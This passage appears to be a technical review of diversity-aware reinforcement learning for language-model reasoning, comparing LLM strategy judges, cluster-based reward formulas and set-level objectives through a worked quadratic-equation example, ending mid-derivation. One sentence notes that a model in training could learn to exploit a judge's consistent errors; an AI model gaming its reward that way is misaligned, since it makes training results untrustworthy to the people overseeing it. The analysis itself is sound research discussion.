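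GPT-5.2 also compared short solution plans, without calculations, when Lee and colleagues selected problems with several possible strategies. On 50 human-labeled problems, its precision was 96% (the share of its positive verdicts that were right) and its recall was 87% (the share of true positives it found). This is an encouraging sign that it can compare strategies, but a judge used during training must first find the plan inside a full solution.

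Education research provides some support for language-model judges. Nam, Langlois and colleagues (2026) measured similarity by asking experts which of several annotations was the odd one out. The annotations were open-ended comments of the kind a language model might write about a student's mathematical reasoning. Prompted language models came closer to the experts' choices than text embeddings or topic models did. This is a reason to prefer a judge to a text distance, but the study didn't test solutions to problems, so it doesn't provide an error rate for judging whether two solutions use the same strategy.

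### How wrong verdicts become wrong clusters

A judge that is right about most pairs can still produce bad clusters. Suppose that eight rollouts solve a quadratic equation, seven with the formula and one by factoring. They make 28 pairs, of which 21 share a strategy and seven do not. Suppose also that the judge is wrong on 22% of each kind of pair, in line with the overall error rate of Li and colleagues' open-ended classifier. It will then give about six wrong verdicts:

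| True relation | Pairs | Expected "same" verdicts | Expected "different" verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same strategy | 21 | 16.4 | 4.6 |
| Different strategies | 7 | 1.5 | 5.5 |

Almost half of the "different" verdicts are wrong, even though 78% of all verdicts are right. The share of "different" verdicts that are wrong grows as the group becomes less varied, because there are fewer real differences to find. If all eight rollouts used the formula, every "different" verdict would be wrong. A judge with a fixed error rate therefore identifies novelty less reliably as the model's outputs become less varied, which is when a novelty bonus would be most useful.

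The harm from wrong verdicts depends on how the program turns verdicts into clusters. One simple rule links any two responses that the judge labels "same" and puts all responses connected by a chain of links into one cluster. Under this rule, a single false "same" can merge two clusters. The factoring solution keeps its own cluster only if all seven verdicts about it are right. With 78% accuracy and independent errors, the probability of that is $0.78^7 \approx 0.18$. Two clusters of four responses each would have only about a 2% chance of getting correct verdicts on all 16 pairs between them. A judge with 97% accuracy, which GPT-5.2 achieved on clear pairs, would keep the factoring solution separate about 80% of the time.

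A judge's errors are unlikely to be independent, because a judge that misses the difference between factoring and the formula in one pair will probably miss it in others. If the seven verdicts from a judge with 78% accuracy were always right or wrong together, the factoring solution would keep its own cluster 78% of the time. The true figure should be between that and the 18% expected if errors were independent.

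NoveltyBench compares each new response with one random member of each existing cluster. This rule has another weakness because a false "different" can start a cluster that shouldn't exist. A false "same" misplaces one response but doesn't directly merge two existing clusters. If all eight rollouts used the formula, they would end up together only if each of the last seven matched the member chosen for comparison. The chance of that would again be $0.78^7$, or 18%. In the other 82% of groups, at least one ordinary solution would look rare.

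Li and colleagues' paper leaves some doubt about which rule they use. They write that responses predicted to be equivalent form clusters, but don't say what happens when the verdicts conflict. Their formula scores each response by averaging its pairwise comparisons with the others, which requires no clusters. The two descriptions can give different scores only if the verdicts are not transitive.

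Averaging would limit the harm from a single error, since one wrong verdict changes a response's score by only one seventh. In the example, the factoring solution differs from all seven others, so it should score 1, but with a 22% error rate its expected score is 0.78. Each formula solution should score $1/7 \approx 0.14$ but would average 0.30. The factoring solution would still score highest in most groups, but by a smaller margin.

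A judge that sorts the whole group can't give contradictory verdicts, but one misplaced response affects many pairs. If the judge put one of the formula solutions in the factoring cluster, it would wrongly separate that solution from the six other formula solutions and wrongly join it to the factoring solution, so seven of the 28 pairs would be wrong. A judge that places seven of eight responses correctly can therefore have a pairwise accuracy of only 75%, and its score can't be compared directly with that of a classifier that judges each pair separately. Lee and colleagues' human labels cover isolated pairs, so they don't show how well GPT-5.2 sorts eight solutions at once.

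Consistent errors are more worrying than random ones. Random errors add noise, but over thousands of groups they don't favor any particular style of response for long. If a judge always misclassified a certain layout as a new strategy, it would reward that layout every time, and the model in training could learn to exploit the error.

### Calls, context length and cost

The table compares what each judge must read for a group of eight rollouts. The last column excludes the instructions and assumes that every rollout reaches its maximum length, though most will be shorter.

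| Judge | What it reads together | Calls per group | Maximum rollout text in one call |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues, open-ended: ModernBERT-base | Two responses | Up to 28 | 2,048 tokens |
| Li and colleagues, mathematics: Qwen3-Embedding-4B | Two solutions | Up to 28 | 16,384 tokens |
| Hu and colleagues: 32 or 72 billion parameters | All eight rollouts | 1, plus 2 short conversions | 32,768 tokens for Qwen2.5; 163,840 for Qwen3 and OLMo |
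| Orney and colleagues: Qwen3-4B-Instruct | All eight rollouts | 1 | 32,768 tokens |

A trained classifier does not always need less compute than a prompted judge. If it compares all 28 pairs, it reads each response seven times, so the mathematics classifier would process seven times as much text as a prompted judge of the same size that reads the group once. But the classifier only has to output a verdict, while the prompted judge has to write its descriptions one token at a time, which is slow. The open-ended classifier has a clearer advantage because ModernBERT-base is so small.

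Judges that read the whole group at once have trouble with long solutions. Orney and colleagues warn that clustering every response in one call requires reasoning over a long context, which is still difficult for many judges. Lee and colleagues limit first-round batches to eight solutions, although the final call, which sorts one representative from each cluster, can include more. They also cap their in-loop judge's hidden reasoning at 2,048 tokens and turn off extended reasoning for GPT-5.2 because it made little difference to performance.

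Judging by Lee and colleagues' own figures, the fees for using a commercial judge during training would probably have been modest, though they considered them too expensive. They paid about $7 in GPT-5.2 fees to measure the strategy coverage of one trained model, which meant sorting up to 64 solutions to each of 150 problems. Selecting suitable problems from the 7,500 in the MATH training set cost another $110. With 16 to 64 correct solutions per problem, sorted in batches of eight and then merged in a final call, the $7 paid for roughly 450 to 1,350 calls. Their training run had 100 steps with 128 problems each, or 12,800 groups to sort, which would have cost about $70 to $200 at one call per group. Orney and colleagues' longer run, with 850 steps of 128 prompts, would have cost about $560 to $1,700.

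Delay may be a bigger obstacle than price. Lee and colleagues used OpenAI's Batch API, a discounted service that can take hours to return results. That is fine for measuring a finished model, but during training, each model update has to wait for the verdicts on its batch of rollouts, which are needed to compute their advantages.

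## Rewarding each response for being unlike the others

Once the judge has sorted a group of responses into clusters, the training program converts the clusters into advantages. The most direct methods score each response separately, according to how many other responses share its cluster. Some multiply the reward by a diversity score, some divide the advantage by the size of the cluster, and some add a bonus to the reward. All of them usually favour a rare correct solution over a common one. They differ in whether they still encourage a correct solution that uses the usual method, and in whether they penalise a failed attempt more or less when its approach is new.

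A single group of eight rollouts is enough to show the differences. Suppose a model tries to solve $x^2 - 5x + 6 = 0$ eight times:

- Five rollouts use the quadratic formula. Four of these are correct and one contains a slip.
- One factors the equation, correctly.
- One completes the square, correctly.
- One reads the roots off a sketched graph and gets them wrong.

If the judge gives each method its own cluster, the clusters have five, one, one and one members. Ordinary GRPO doesn't use the clusters, so as before, it gives every correct rollout an advantage of 0.58 and every wrong one −1.73.

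### Multiplying the reward

Li and colleagues call their method DARLING, short for Diversity-Aware Reinforcement Learning. Its diversity score is the share of the other responses that differ from response $y_i$:

$$\text{Div}(y_i) = \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} d(y_i, y_j)$$

Here $n$ is the size of the group, and $d$ should be 1 if the classifier labels two responses different and 0 if it labels them the same. The published definition reverses this. It sets $d$ equal to the classifier's output, which is 1 for *equivalent* responses, so the most repetitive responses would get the highest scores. The paper's worked example shows the intended scoring. Of four jokes about programming, two play on the double meaning of "bug" and the other two resemble nothing else in the group. Each "bug" joke differs from two of the three others and scores 2/3, while the remaining jokes score 3/3. The published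 definition would instead give each "bug" joke 1/3 and the remaining jokes 0.

The training reward is the product of quality and difference:

$$r_{\text{DARLING}}(y_i) = r(y_i) \times \text{Norm}\big(\text{Div}(y_i)\big)$$

Li and colleagues say only that Norm brings the scores between 0 and 1. Div is already in that range, so the figures below assume that Norm leaves it unchanged, which is the simplest reading. The advantage is this reward minus the group's mean reward. Li and colleagues drop GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which can magnify noise in a reward model's scores.

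In the example, each formula solution differs from three of the seven others and scores $3/7 \approx 0.43$. The other three rollouts score 1. After multiplication, the four correct formula solutions have a reward of 0.43, factoring and completing the square have 1, and both wrong rollouts have 0. The mean is 0.46, which gives advantages of −0.04, +0.54 and −0.46 respectively. Training therefore slightly discourages each correct formula solution because four other rollouts used the same method.

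This is how the product can undo a collapse that has already happened. If all eight rollouts in a group are correct and each uses one of two methods, the more common method has a negative advantage. With seven formula solutions and one factoring solution, the advantages are −0.11 and +0.75. The product pulls the model toward using both methods equally often.

### Dividing the advantage

Hu and colleagues leave the reward alone and change the advantage. They call the method Uniqueness-Aware RL. If $f_i$ is the number of rollouts in response $i$'s cluster, including itself, the new advantage is

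$$A_i = \frac{1}{f_i^{\alpha}} \cdot \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma + \varepsilon}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards and $\varepsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The exponent $\alpha$ lies between 0 and 1 and sets the strength of the effect. At 0 the formula is ordinary GRPO.

With $\alpha = 1$, each rollout in the formula cluster keeps a fifth of its GRPO advantage. The advantages of the four correct ones drop from 0.58 to 0.12, while those for factoring and completing the square stay at 0.58. The weight never exceeds 1, so it only shrinks the advantages of common strategies, although Hu and colleagues describe rare correct strategies as receiving amplified advantages.

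The same weight applies to mistakes. The formula solution with a slip drops from −1.73 to −0.35, but the failed graph solution is alone in its cluster and stays at −1.73. A failed new method is therefore penalised five times as heavily as a failed common one. With $\alpha = 0.5$ the ratio falls to $\sqrt{5} \approx 2.2$, but any positive $\alpha$ penalises the new method more, which is odd for a method meant to encourage exploration. Hu and colleagues correctly note that wrong rollouts typically remain penalised whatever their weight, but the weight determines the size of the penalty. Applying the weight only to positive advantages would remove the difference, but every wrong formula solution would then receive the full penalty.

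Dividing by cluster size also does less to reverse a collapse than it seems to. With $\alpha = 1$, the correct solutions in a cluster share at most one solution's worth of encouragement, however many there are. A common method therefore gains nothing from appearing more often within a group, but it still gains from appearing in more groups. Suppose one correct method has a probability of 90%, another has a probability of 1%, and the remaining rollouts fail in other ways. The common method appears in practically every group of eight, and the rare one in about 8% of them. Over many groups, the common method receives roughly 13 times as much encouragement, compared with about 90 times under GRPO. The gap between the two methods should still widen, but more slowly.

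### Adding a bonus

The third approach adds a diversity term to the reward, with a coefficient $\lambda$ that sets its weight. Orney and colleagues use a version of this, which they call GRPO+DIV, as a baseline for their own method. For a group of $N$ rollouts, the reward is $r_i + \lambda d_i$, with

$$d_i = \frac{N/f_i - 1}{N - 1}$$

This is Hu and colleagues' weight for $\alpha = 1$, rescaled to run from 0 for a response whose cluster fills the group to 1 for a response alone in its cluster. The advantage is again the reward minus the group's mean reward.

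In the example, the formula solutions have $d = 0.09$ and the others have $d = 1$. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the advantages are +0.08 for a correct formula solution, +0.54 each for factoring and completing the square, −0.92 for the failed formula solution, and −0.46 for the failed graph solution. The added bonus therefore treats failure in the opposite way to Hu and colleagues' formula, because it penalizes the new method half as much as the common one.

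With a large enough $\lambda$, the bonus would outweigh correctness. When $\lambda$ is above 1.09, the wrong graph solution gets a higher reward than a correct formula solution. Above 1.31, the wrong solution's advantage becomes positive, so training would make it more likely.

Several groups prevent this by paying the bonus only to correct responses. *DSDR* (2026), a method for encouraging exploration in reasoning, uses the reward

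$$\tilde{r}_i = r_i + \lambda \, \bar{d}_i \, \mathbb{1}(r_i = 1)$$

where $\bar{d}_i$ is a diversity score clipped at a fixed ceiling and the last factor is 1 for a correct response and 0 otherwise. *LLMs as Adaptive Meta-Solvers* (2026), which trains models on industrial optimisation problems, also adds a larger bonus for correct rollouts with underrepresented strategies. With the same $d$ and $\lambda = 0.5$ as before, restricting the bonus gives +0.15 to a correct formula solution, +0.60 to the two rarer correct methods and −0.90 to both failures.

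The table lists the advantages. Their sizes can be compared within a column but not between columns, because those in the first and third columns are divided by the standard deviation and the others aren't.

| Rollout | GRPO | Multiplied reward | Divided advantage, α = 1 | Bonus for all, λ = 0.5 | Bonus for correct only, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, correct (four) | +0.58 | −0.04 | +0.12 | +0.08 | +0.15 |
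| Factoring or completing the square, correct | +0.58 | +0.54 | +0.58 | +0.54 | +0.60 |
| Formula, wrong | −1.73 | −0.46 | −0.35 | −0.92 | −0.90 |
| Graph, wrong | −1.73 | −0.46 | −1.73 | −0.46 | −0.90 |

A model will often be worse at an unfamiliar method than at its usual one. How often a new method must succeed before training encourages it on average depends on the formula. When one rollout tries a method that no other rollout used, and the group's averages are held fixed, GRPO makes that method more likely only if it succeeds more than 75% of the time, which is the group's overall accuracy. Hu and colleagues' formula, which divides the advantage, leaves this threshold at 75% because a response on its own has a weight of 1, so it gives an unreliable new method no direct help. The threshold is about 60% with a bonus for correct responses only, and about 46% with either the multiplied reward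 or the bonus for all responses. (The last two match by coincidence in this example.)

### How quickly the credit falls

The formulas also differ in how much a response loses when others share its method. For a group of eight, the diversity terms are:

| Size of the response's cluster | 1 | 2 | 4 | 7 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplied reward: share of others that differ | 1 | 0.86 | 0.57 | 0.14 | 0 |
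| Divided advantage, α = 1: weight | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Added bonus: $d$ | 1 | 0.43 | 0.14 | 0.02 | 0 |

When a second response uses the same method, the score in DARLING falls by only a seventh, while the other two fall by half or more. This matters because judges make mistakes. If a judge wrongly groups the factoring solution with the one that completes the square, each keeps 86% of its score under DARLING but only 50% of its weight under Hu and colleagues' formula. A smaller $\alpha$ would reduce the loss in that formula, and with $\alpha = 0.5$ each would keep 71%.

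Wrong rollouts affect these numbers too, because a correct answer can earn credit for differing from a wrong one. In the example, each correct formula solution earns 3/7 under DARLING, and one of those three sevenths comes from differing from the failed graph solution.

On hard problems, wrong rollouts can instead reduce the credit a correct one gets. Suppose seven rollouts try the same method, only one of them succeeds, and the eighth is an unrelated wrong guess. GRPO would give the success an advantage of 2.65, which seems right for the only correct answer in the group. Dividing by the cluster size of seven cuts it to 0.38. DARLING doesn't divide by the standard deviation, so it reduces the advantage from 0.88 to 0.13. Both formulas reduce the advantage because six failures share the success's method. With $\lambda = 0.5$, the bonus for all responses leaves the success with an advantage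 of 0.81, but it also gives the wrong guess +0.30 simply for being unlike the rest.

Lee and colleagues avoid the discount by giving their judge only the correct rollouts. The size of a cluster then measures how common a method is among successes, and a lone success always counts as rare. This seems the better choice whenever a program can check the answers, and it also gives the judge less text to read.

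### When every response is right, wrong or alike

Some groups lack a contrast that a formula needs. The next table gives the advantages for three such groups. In each of the last two groups, seven rollouts use one method and the eighth uses another.

| Group of eight | Multiplied reward | Divided advantage, α = 1 | Bonus for all, λ = 0.5 | Bonus for correct only, λ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six right, two wrong, one method | 0 for all | +0.07 right, −0.22 wrong | +0.25 right, −0.75 wrong | +0.25 right, −0.75 wrong |
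| All right, two methods | −0.11 common, +0.75 rare | 0 for all | −0.06 common, +0.43 rare | −0.06 common, +0.43 rare |
| All wrong, two methods | 0 for all | 0 for all | −0.06 common, +0.43 rare | 0 for all |

In the first group, no response differs from any other, so every diversity score is 0. DARLING multiplies by this score, so a correct solution gets the same reward as a wrong one, and the model would learn nothing about the problem from that group. *Ask to Distill* (2026), which trains a model to write practice questions for a student model, similarly multiplies each question's reward by a factor that shrinks as its cluster grows. At the higher settings of its diversity coefficient, a batch that falls entirely in one cluster gets a reward of 0.

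Whether this happens in DARLING depends on Norm. If Norm turned a set of equal scores into 1s, it would restore the ordinary reward. Another common choice, rescaling the scores so that the lowest in the group becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1, would make the problem worse. In the worked example, the four correct formula solutions would score 0 and so get the same advantage as the two wrong rollouts (−0.25), even though the group contains four methods. The paper's one-line description of Norm fits any of these functions.

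Classifier errors would restore some of the signal. Li and colleagues' mathematics classifier disagreed with its reference labels on 11% of pairs. If it wrongly separated 11% of the pairs in a group with a single method, correct solutions would have an average score of 0.11 and wrong ones would still have a reward of 0. Correct solutions would still earn more than wrong ones, but by about a ninth of the usual margin, and which correct solutions gained most would be random.

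Hu and colleagues' formula still distinguishes right responses from wrong ones in such a group, but at an eighth of the usual strength. Problems on which the model uses one method therefore count for less than problems on which it uses several, which shifts training away from problems that allow only one sensible method. A uniform reduction would matter little, because they train with AdamW, an optimiser that largely compensates for changes in the overall size of the updates. Hu and colleagues mention that one could normalise the weights within each problem, which would remove the imbalance between problems.

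The second group shows a weakness of dividing the advantage, because no weight can change GRPO's advantages of 0. The rare method gets no encouragement, even though the model used both methods successfully. Groups with no mistakes become more common as the model improves. If it solves a problem 90% of the time, 43% of its groups for that problem will contain no mistakes. Hu and colleagues trained on 8,523 problems from the three hardest of the five levels in MATH, which should reduce the number of such groups. DARLING avoids the problem by applying the diversity score before subtracting the mean, so the rewards differ even when all the answers are right.

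In the third group, only the unrestricted bonus gives any signal. Orney and colleagues argue that training should sometimes reward a novel failure. In their example, a model tries dynamic programming, an efficient technique, on a programming problem. Even if its first versions fail the tests, it should keep refining the idea instead of going back to an exhaustive search that it knows how to write but that won't scale. But a failed response provides little evidence that its method would ever work, and an unusual mistake earns as much as a promising idea. If the model never solves a problem, it would learn from that problem only through the bonus.

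No formula can reward a method that is missing from the group, so a bonus for rare methods can only help a model keep using methods it already samples occasionally. *MaD-RL* (2026), which trains a model to match a target distribution over answer categories, notes the same limit for its own rewards.

### Whether to multiply or add

Li and colleagues multiply the quality and diversity scores because the two are on different scales. A reward model's scores might range over ten points while the diversity score ranges over one, so a plain sum would mostly reflect quality. With multiplication, rescaling the quality score by any positive constant changes all of DARLING's rewards by the same factor without changing their order, so there is no coefficient to tune. *Ask to Distill* gives the same reason for multiplying.

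But the ranking by product depends on where the zero of the quality scale lies. If one response has a quality score of 3 and a diversity score of 0.5, and another has 2 and 1, the products are 1.5 and 2, so the rarer response wins. If we subtract 4 from both quality scores, the first response is still better by one point, but the products become −0.5 and −2, and the rarer response loses. When quality scores are negative, the product rewards bad responses for being common. Reward models of the type that Li and colleagues use learn from comparisons, so only the differences between their scores for the same prompt have a clear meaning, and the zero is arbitrary. If quality and diversity were added instead, subtracting the group's mean would cancel the shift.

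The zero point of the diversity score also matters, because adding a constant $c$ to the score turns the product $r \times d$ into $r \times d + c\,r$, which increases the weight on ordinary quality. *MaD-RL* points out this effect in its "gated" reward, $r(1 + \lambda d)$. When $r$ is 0 or 1, this is the same as the bonus for correct responses in *DSDR*, so multiplying and adding are less different than they first appear. Under the gated reward, a correct response gets at least 1 however common its method is, and a group with a single method gets the ordinary GRPO signal. For checkable tasks, this seems to avoid the worst failures of the other formulas, though it brings back the coefficient that Li and colleagues wanted to avoid.

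A bonus for correct responses can still reduce accuracy. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a model that is right 90% of the time and never repeats a method would average a reward of $0.9 \times 1.5 = 1.35$, while a model that is always right by the same method would average 1. Under DARLING the second model would average 0, less than a model that is right half the time by a different method each time. The theoretical analysis in *DSDR* assumes a strict gap between the best achievable accuracy and the next best. With such a gap, a small enough bonus could never give the less accurate model the higher reward. But a neural network's accuracy can usually fall in tiny steps, so the assumption probably doesn't hold in practice, and choosing $\lambda$ still means judging how much accuracy is worth trading for variety.

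Li and colleagues compared the two approaches by training Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on open-ended requests. Before adding the two terms, they standardised each by subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation. AlpacaEval measures how often a judge model prefers a response to one from a reference model, corrected here for length. Arena-Hard makes similar comparisons on harder requests.

| Training reward | AlpacaEval, length-controlled | AlpacaEval, uncorrected | Arena-Hard, creative writing | Arena-Hard, hard prompts | NoveltyBench, distinct answers |
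|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quality only | 48.74% | 57.01% | 61.1% | 33.9% | 2.08 |
| Quality + diversity | 53.17% | 60.82% | 69.2% | 32.7% | 5.23 |
| Quality × diversity | 55.15% | 65.34% | 68.8% | 31.1% | 5.49 |

The product did better on AlpacaEval and NoveltyBench, and the sum was slightly ahead on both parts of Arena-Hard. Most of these differences are small. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so sampling error alone could account for a gap of two points, though the 4.5-point gap in the uncorrected win rate is harder to explain that way. Li and colleagues trained only one model per method, so it is unclear how much the results would vary between runs. They justify the product mainly by its simplicity. Both methods differ much more from training for quality alone than from each other, which suggests that including a diversity term matters more than how it is combined with quality.

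This comparison doesn't settle the question for mathematics, where wrong answers have a reward of exactly 0 and the formulas treat novel failures differently. The closest evidence comes from Orney and colleagues' GRPO+DIV baseline, trained on mathematics problems with the unrestricted bonus. The number of distinct strategies among its correct rollouts stayed roughly flat, while under plain GRPO it began to fall after about 200 steps. For much of training, GRPO+DIV also found at least one correct answer to a larger share of the problems than GRPO did. On held-out tests, however, the original model overtook both from as few as 32 attempts per problem. The bonus seems to have prevented some narrowing without adding much variety, but this is uncertain because the strategy counts came from the in-loop judge. Orney and colleagues plot only one version of the baseline, so a different $\lambda$ might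 have done better.

Orney and colleagues object to both the sum and the product. With a sum, a response can earn a high reward by being either right or unusual, and the balance depends on a coefficient that may need adjusting as the model improves. With $\lambda = 0.5$, a wrong response can never have a positive advantage once the model is right more than half the time. A product computed for each response separately gives a wrong response no reward, even if it introduces a method that would make the group more useful. They therefore score whole sets of responses, so that a wrong but novel response can share the credit that correct ones in the same set earn.

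## Rewarding whole sets of responses

Poly-EPO, a method from Orney and colleagues, gives every response in a set the same score, which is high only if the set contains both correct answers and different strategies. The main dispute about the method is whether a wrong answer should score higher because other answers in its set are correct.

### From grid worlds to language models

*Polychromic Objectives for Reinforcement Learning* (Hamid, Orney and colleagues, 2025) introduced *set reinforcement learning*. Ordinary reinforcement learning maximises the expected reward of one response. Set reinforcement learning maximises $\mathbb{E}[f(y_1, \dots, y_n)]$, where $f$ scores $n$ responses that the model samples independently. The two objectives differ only if the value of a response depends on the others in its set. If $f$ were the average reward, for example, the expected score would equal the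 expected reward of one response.

Hamid and colleagues multiply the average reward by a measure of the set's diversity and call the product a *polychromic* (many-coloured) objective. They tested it in BabyAI and Minigrid, two collections of simple games in which an agent moves through rooms and follows instructions such as "go to the red ball". They needed no judge because a program could record which rooms the agent visited. Two attempts counted as different if the agent visited different sets of rooms.

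Their algorithm, a version of PPO, resets the game to states the agent has already reached, runs eight new attempts from each, and forms sets of four from them. They compared it with PPO and an older algorithm, REINFORCE, each with and without a bonus for rarely tried actions. Their algorithm had the highest success rate in three of five families of tasks and came within a percentage point of the best baseline in the other two. In one family, "Goto", it succeeded 80.2% of the time, against 73.4% for the best baseline. The gap widened when the researchers moved the agent's starting point to other rooms, with success rates of 60.6% against 41.3%. The extra routes seem to have helped, and errors by a judge can't explain the result.

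Resetting to many intermediate states would take a lot of compute for long texts. Orney and colleagues avoid this by building their sets from the group of rollouts GRPO already samples for each prompt.

### Scoring every subset

For a set $G$ of $n$ responses, Poly-EPO's score is

$$f(G) = \left(\frac{1}{n}\sum_{y_i \in G} r_i\right) \times \frac{\text{number of distinct clusters in } G}{n}$$

The algorithm has five steps:

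1. Sample $N$ responses to a prompt and check each answer.
2. Ask the judge to sort all $N$ responses into clusters.
3. Form every subset of size $n$ and compute its score.
4. Subtract the mean score of all the subsets from each score. The result is the subset's advantage.
5. Give each response the average advantage of the subsets that contain it. This is its *marginal set advantage*, and it replaces the usual advantage in the update.

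Orney and colleagues use $N = 8$ and $n = 4$, which gives 70 subsets. The judge runs once per group, so scoring the subsets only requires counting.

Sets of two are easier to score by hand. The eight rollouts in the quadratic example form 28 pairs. Four are correct formula solutions, one is a wrong formula solution, two are correct solutions, one each by factoring and completing the square, and one is a wrong solution read off a graph. Two correct formula solutions score $1 \times \frac{1}{2} = 0.5$. A correct formula solution scores 1 when paired with the factoring solution and $\frac{1}{2} \times 1 = 0.5$ when paired with the wrong graph solution. The mean over all 28 pairs is 0.61.

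The factoring solution belongs to seven pairs. Five of them contain another correct solution and score 1, and two contain a wrong one and score 0.5. The solution's average is 0.86, so its advantage is +0.25. The failed graph solution scores 0.5 with each of the six correct solutions and 0 with the other failure. Its average is 0.43, so its advantage is −0.18.

The table repeats the calculation for larger sets. Its last row uses the previous section's test to show how often a method that only one rollout tried must succeed before training encourages it on average, with the group's averages held fixed.

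| Rollout | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | n = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Formula, correct (four) | 0 | −0.022 | −0.018 | −0.011 |
| Factoring or completing the square, correct | +0.25 | +0.152 | +0.089 | +0.051 |
| Graph, wrong | −0.18 | −0.033 | 0 | +0.006 |
| Formula, wrong | −0.32 | −0.181 | −0.107 | −0.063 |
| Success rate a new method needs | 42% | 18% | 0% | 0% |

At $n = 4$, the setting that Orney and colleagues use, the failed graph solution has an advantage of 0, slightly better than that of a correct formula solution. Its advantage is positive when $n$ is 5 or more. In the earlier version by Hamid and colleagues, a set with no variety scores 0 instead of $1/n$ of its average reward. This change alone would raise the graph solution's advantage at $n = 4$ from 0 to +0.014.

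### Why the estimate is unbiased

Training should follow the gradient of $\mathbb{E}[f]$, the direction in which small changes to the model raise the expected score fastest. For one set of independent samples, the quantity

$$f(G) \sum_{y_i \in G} \nabla \log \pi(y_i)$$

equals that gradient on average. The term $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$ is the direction that makes response $y_i$ more likely, and every member of the set has the same multiplier, $f(G)$.

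Any four of the eight rollouts are independent samples from the model, so the average of the gradient estimates from all 70 subsets has the right expected value, even though the subsets overlap. Regrouping that average by response gives each response a multiplier proportional to the mean score of the subsets that contain it. If we use those mean scores directly as multipliers, the expected total is $N/n$ times the true gradient.

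Subtracting the mean score of all the subsets removes some of this. A subset that doesn't contain $y_i$ has a score independent of $y_i$, and $\nabla \log \pi(y_i)$ averages zero, so such subsets contribute nothing on average. The subsets that do contain $y_i$ remove exactly one copy of the gradient, which leaves

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{i=1}^{N} A_{\text{marg}}(y_i)\, \nabla \log \pi(y_i)\right] = \left(\frac{N}{n} - 1\right) \nabla\, \mathbb{E}[f]$$

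The constant is 3 for pairs and 1 for sets of four. It changes only the step size, so adjusting the learning rate can compensate for it. With $n = 8$ there would be only one subset, so its reward would equal the mean and the constant would be 0.

The proof assumes that a set's score depends only on its members. That isn't quite true here, because the judge reads all eight rollouts together, and whether it puts two in the same cluster may depend on the other six. The practical update also differs from the proof by clipping large changes, as GRPO does. Neither difference seems likely to matter as much as the judge's ordinary mistakes.

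### Where a failed attempt gets its credit

Within a group, the marginal set advantage of a response $y$ is the average score of the subsets that contain $y$, minus the average score of all the subsets. The average of a product is the product of the averages plus the covariance, so

$$A_{\text{marg}}(y) = \big(\bar{r}_y\, \bar{d}_y + \operatorname{Cov}_y(r, d)\big) - \big(\bar{r}\, \bar{d} + \operatorname{Cov}(r, d)\big)$$

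Here $r$ is the average reward of a set and $d$ is its diversity. The subscript $y$ restricts the averages and the covariance to sets that contain $y$. The product term can be large even when $y$ is wrong, because the other $n - 1$ members contribute most of $\bar{r}_y$. The covariance is positive when the more varied sets are also the more accurate ones. Orney and colleagues call this synergy between exploration and exploitation. They point out that a reward that multiplies each response's quality by its difference, such as DARLING's, has no covariance term.

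The quadratic example shows how much each part contributes at $n = 4$:

| Sets that contain | Mean reward | Mean diversity | Product | Covariance | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A correct formula solution | 0.786 | 0.571 | 0.449 | −0.003 | −0.018 |
| Factoring (or completing the square) | 0.786 | 0.714 | 0.561 | −0.008 | +0.089 |
| The wrong graph solution | 0.643 | 0.714 | 0.459 | +0.005 | 0 |
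| The wrong formula solution | 0.643 | 0.571 | 0.367 | −0.010 | −0.107 |
| Anything (all 70 sets) | 0.750 | 0.625 | 0.469 | −0.004 | – |

For the graph solution, the difference in products is −0.010 and the difference in covariances is +0.010, so they cancel. Once the graph solution is in a set, any further variety must come from factoring or completing the square, which are both correct, so the covariance is positive. But the covariance is small in every row. In this example, the failed attempt avoids a penalty mostly because it shares the reward of the correct responses in its set and makes the set more varied.

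Sharing a score would not be enough without the diversity factor. Orney and colleagues consider the pass@n objective, which gives a set of $n$ responses a score of 1 if any of them is correct. If each response is correct with probability $p$, sets that contain a given wrong response score $p(1-p)^{n-1}$ less on average than sets in general, so the wrong response's marginal advantage is never positive.

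### Whether an added bonus loses its pull

Orney and colleagues' case against adding a bonus to the reward concerns what happens as the model improves. With a reward of $r + \lambda d$, where $d$ is now the diversity score of a single response, a wrong response has a positive advantage only if

$$d(y) > \bar{d} + \frac{p}{\lambda}$$

The diversity score can't exceed 1, but the right-hand side grows with accuracy, so no wrong response can pass with $\lambda = 0.5$ once $p$ is above one half.

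The added bonus and Poly-EPO treat a group with seven correct formula solutions and one failed graph solution differently. Under the added bonus with $\lambda = 0.5$, the failed solution has an advantage of −0.45. Under Poly-EPO with sets of four, a set of formula solutions scores $1 \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.25$. Replacing one of them with the failed solution lowers the average reward by a quarter but doubles the number of clusters, so the score rises to $\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{2}{4} = 0.375$. The failed solution therefore has an advantage of +0.063, while each correct solution has −0.009. If only $c$ of the seven formula solutions were correct, the failed graph solution's advantage would be $0.063 \times c/7$. So the incentive to try something new persists as accuracy rises, as Orney and colleagues argue, and in this kind of group it even grows.

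This shows that the two rules behave differently, but not that the set score is better. A fading bonus is a defect only if there are methods worth finding once the model is right most of the time. An added bonus would also keep its influence if $\lambda$ rose in proportion to accuracy.

Orney and colleagues' method has no coefficient to tune, which they also count as an advantage, but changing the set size has a similar effect. In the quadratic example, moving from pairs to sets of four lowers the success rate that a new solution method needs from 42% to 0%. Orney and colleagues acknowledge that the roles of set size and the number of rollouts are not yet well understood.

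### When reinforcing a wrong answer helps

Giving credit for failed attempts makes the most sense when a method is sound but the model can't yet carry it out reliably, as in Orney and colleagues' dynamic programming example. GRPO would make the model use that method less often and so get less practice at it. With that credit, the model would try the method more often, sometimes succeed, and then earn ordinary reward for it.

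Like a bonus added to the reward, though, the set score can't distinguish an attempt that could eventually work from one that never will. Poly-EPO excludes guesses and gibberish, but a coherent solution based on a false assumption can still count as a new strategy. Its credit depends on how rare it is and how well the other rollouts did, not on how close it came to working.

A simplified case shows what this could cost. Suppose a problem has one working method, which the model uses with probability $a$, and that the model otherwise uses a hopeless method that the judge accepts as a strategy. The expected score of a set is then

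$$\mathbb{E}[f] = \frac{2a - a^n}{n}$$

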